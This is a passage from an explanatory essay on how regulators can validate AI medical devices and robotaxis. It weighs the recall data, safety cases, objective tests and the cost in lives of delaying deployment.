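*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, covered 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 had results from a randomised trial. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because makers that validate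 thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways.

The way most of these devices enter the American market helps explain the gaps. The maker usually has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, and it can often do this with stored images. If the older device was never tested at a new hospital, the comparison doesn't show how well the new device would work at one.

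### Documents and performance

Critics of safety cases argue that a company can write a convincing document about an unsafe product. For example, in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that people had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the plane was safe after some 30 years of flying. A robotaxi company that has driven hundreds of millions of miles could likewise assume that its cars can safely handle a hazard they have rarely met.

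Similar objections apply to the SELF DRIVE Act. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, told a congressional hearing that the draft didn't require manufacturers to submit safety cases routinely. Sidley points out that the draft relies on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", although American safety standards must be objective. A regulator who disagreed with a manufacturer's safety case might therefore struggle to enforce that judgement in court. Brooks's objection seems especially strong because the draft would limit states' power once a safety case exists, even if no one in government has read it.

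Objective tests of the kind Morrison wants would solve the enforcement problem, but a published list of tests covers only known scenarios. Developers can also train their systems to pass the listed tests, and the Fail2Drive results suggest that the resulting skill may not carry over when one feature of a route changes. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them each year, much as the Lausanne hospital keeps its test scans private. But American law requires test procedures that allow a manufacturer to check that its vehicle complies, which may leave little room for secret scenarios.

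A test result is hard to dispute, but it provides little evidence about how a system will perform in a city unlike the test conditions. A safety case can address that city, but only if someone independent checks the argument and has the power to reject it. The UN rules combine audits, tests and monitoring, so their effect will depend largely on how strictly national authorities apply them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

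### The cost of waiting for proof

Strict requirements can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled two policies for the United States: allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. The model assumes that someone can tell when the cars have become 10% safer, which is hardest to establish for deaths.

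A rough calculation shows how sure a regulator needs to be that robotaxis are safer than human drivers before allowing them. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and robotaxis could take over a tenth of its driving. If they halve the death rate for that driving, they save 2,000 lives a year. If they are 20% more dangerous than people, they cause 800 more deaths a year. On these numbers alone, the country should allow them if the chance that they halve the death rate is above 800/2,800, or about 29%. A regulator who insisted on 95% confidence would give far more weight to deaths caused by robotaxis than to deaths they could have prevented.

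However, a country could start by letting robotaxis do 0.1% of all driving, rather than a tenth or none. At that scale, the more dangerous kind would cause about eight extra deaths a year instead of 800. In the United States, 0.1% is roughly 3 billion miles a year, about 16 times the pace of Waymo's fleet in spring 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 40 deaths at the assumed rate, and a fleet twice as safe would have about 20. That difference would almost always be enough to show within a year that the fleet was safer.

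The result would apply only to the conditions the fleet drove in. A company could use that evidence to carry passengers in clear weather while it continued to test in snow with safety drivers, so requiring strict proof for snow would not delay the benefits in clear weather. Hospitals can do the same. In GEMINI, the breast-screening software found extra cancers while human readers still made every routine decision, so patients benefited before anyone had shown that the software could safely replace a reader.

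The case for introducing a program early is stronger where the existing service is poor. Some Thai patients waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs. A program that made somewhat more mistakes than a specialist might still have prevented more blindness by giving results the same day. A regulator who compares the program only with the best specialists will miss this benefit. Comparing it with the existing service requires data on how that service performs, including how many patients never get a result.
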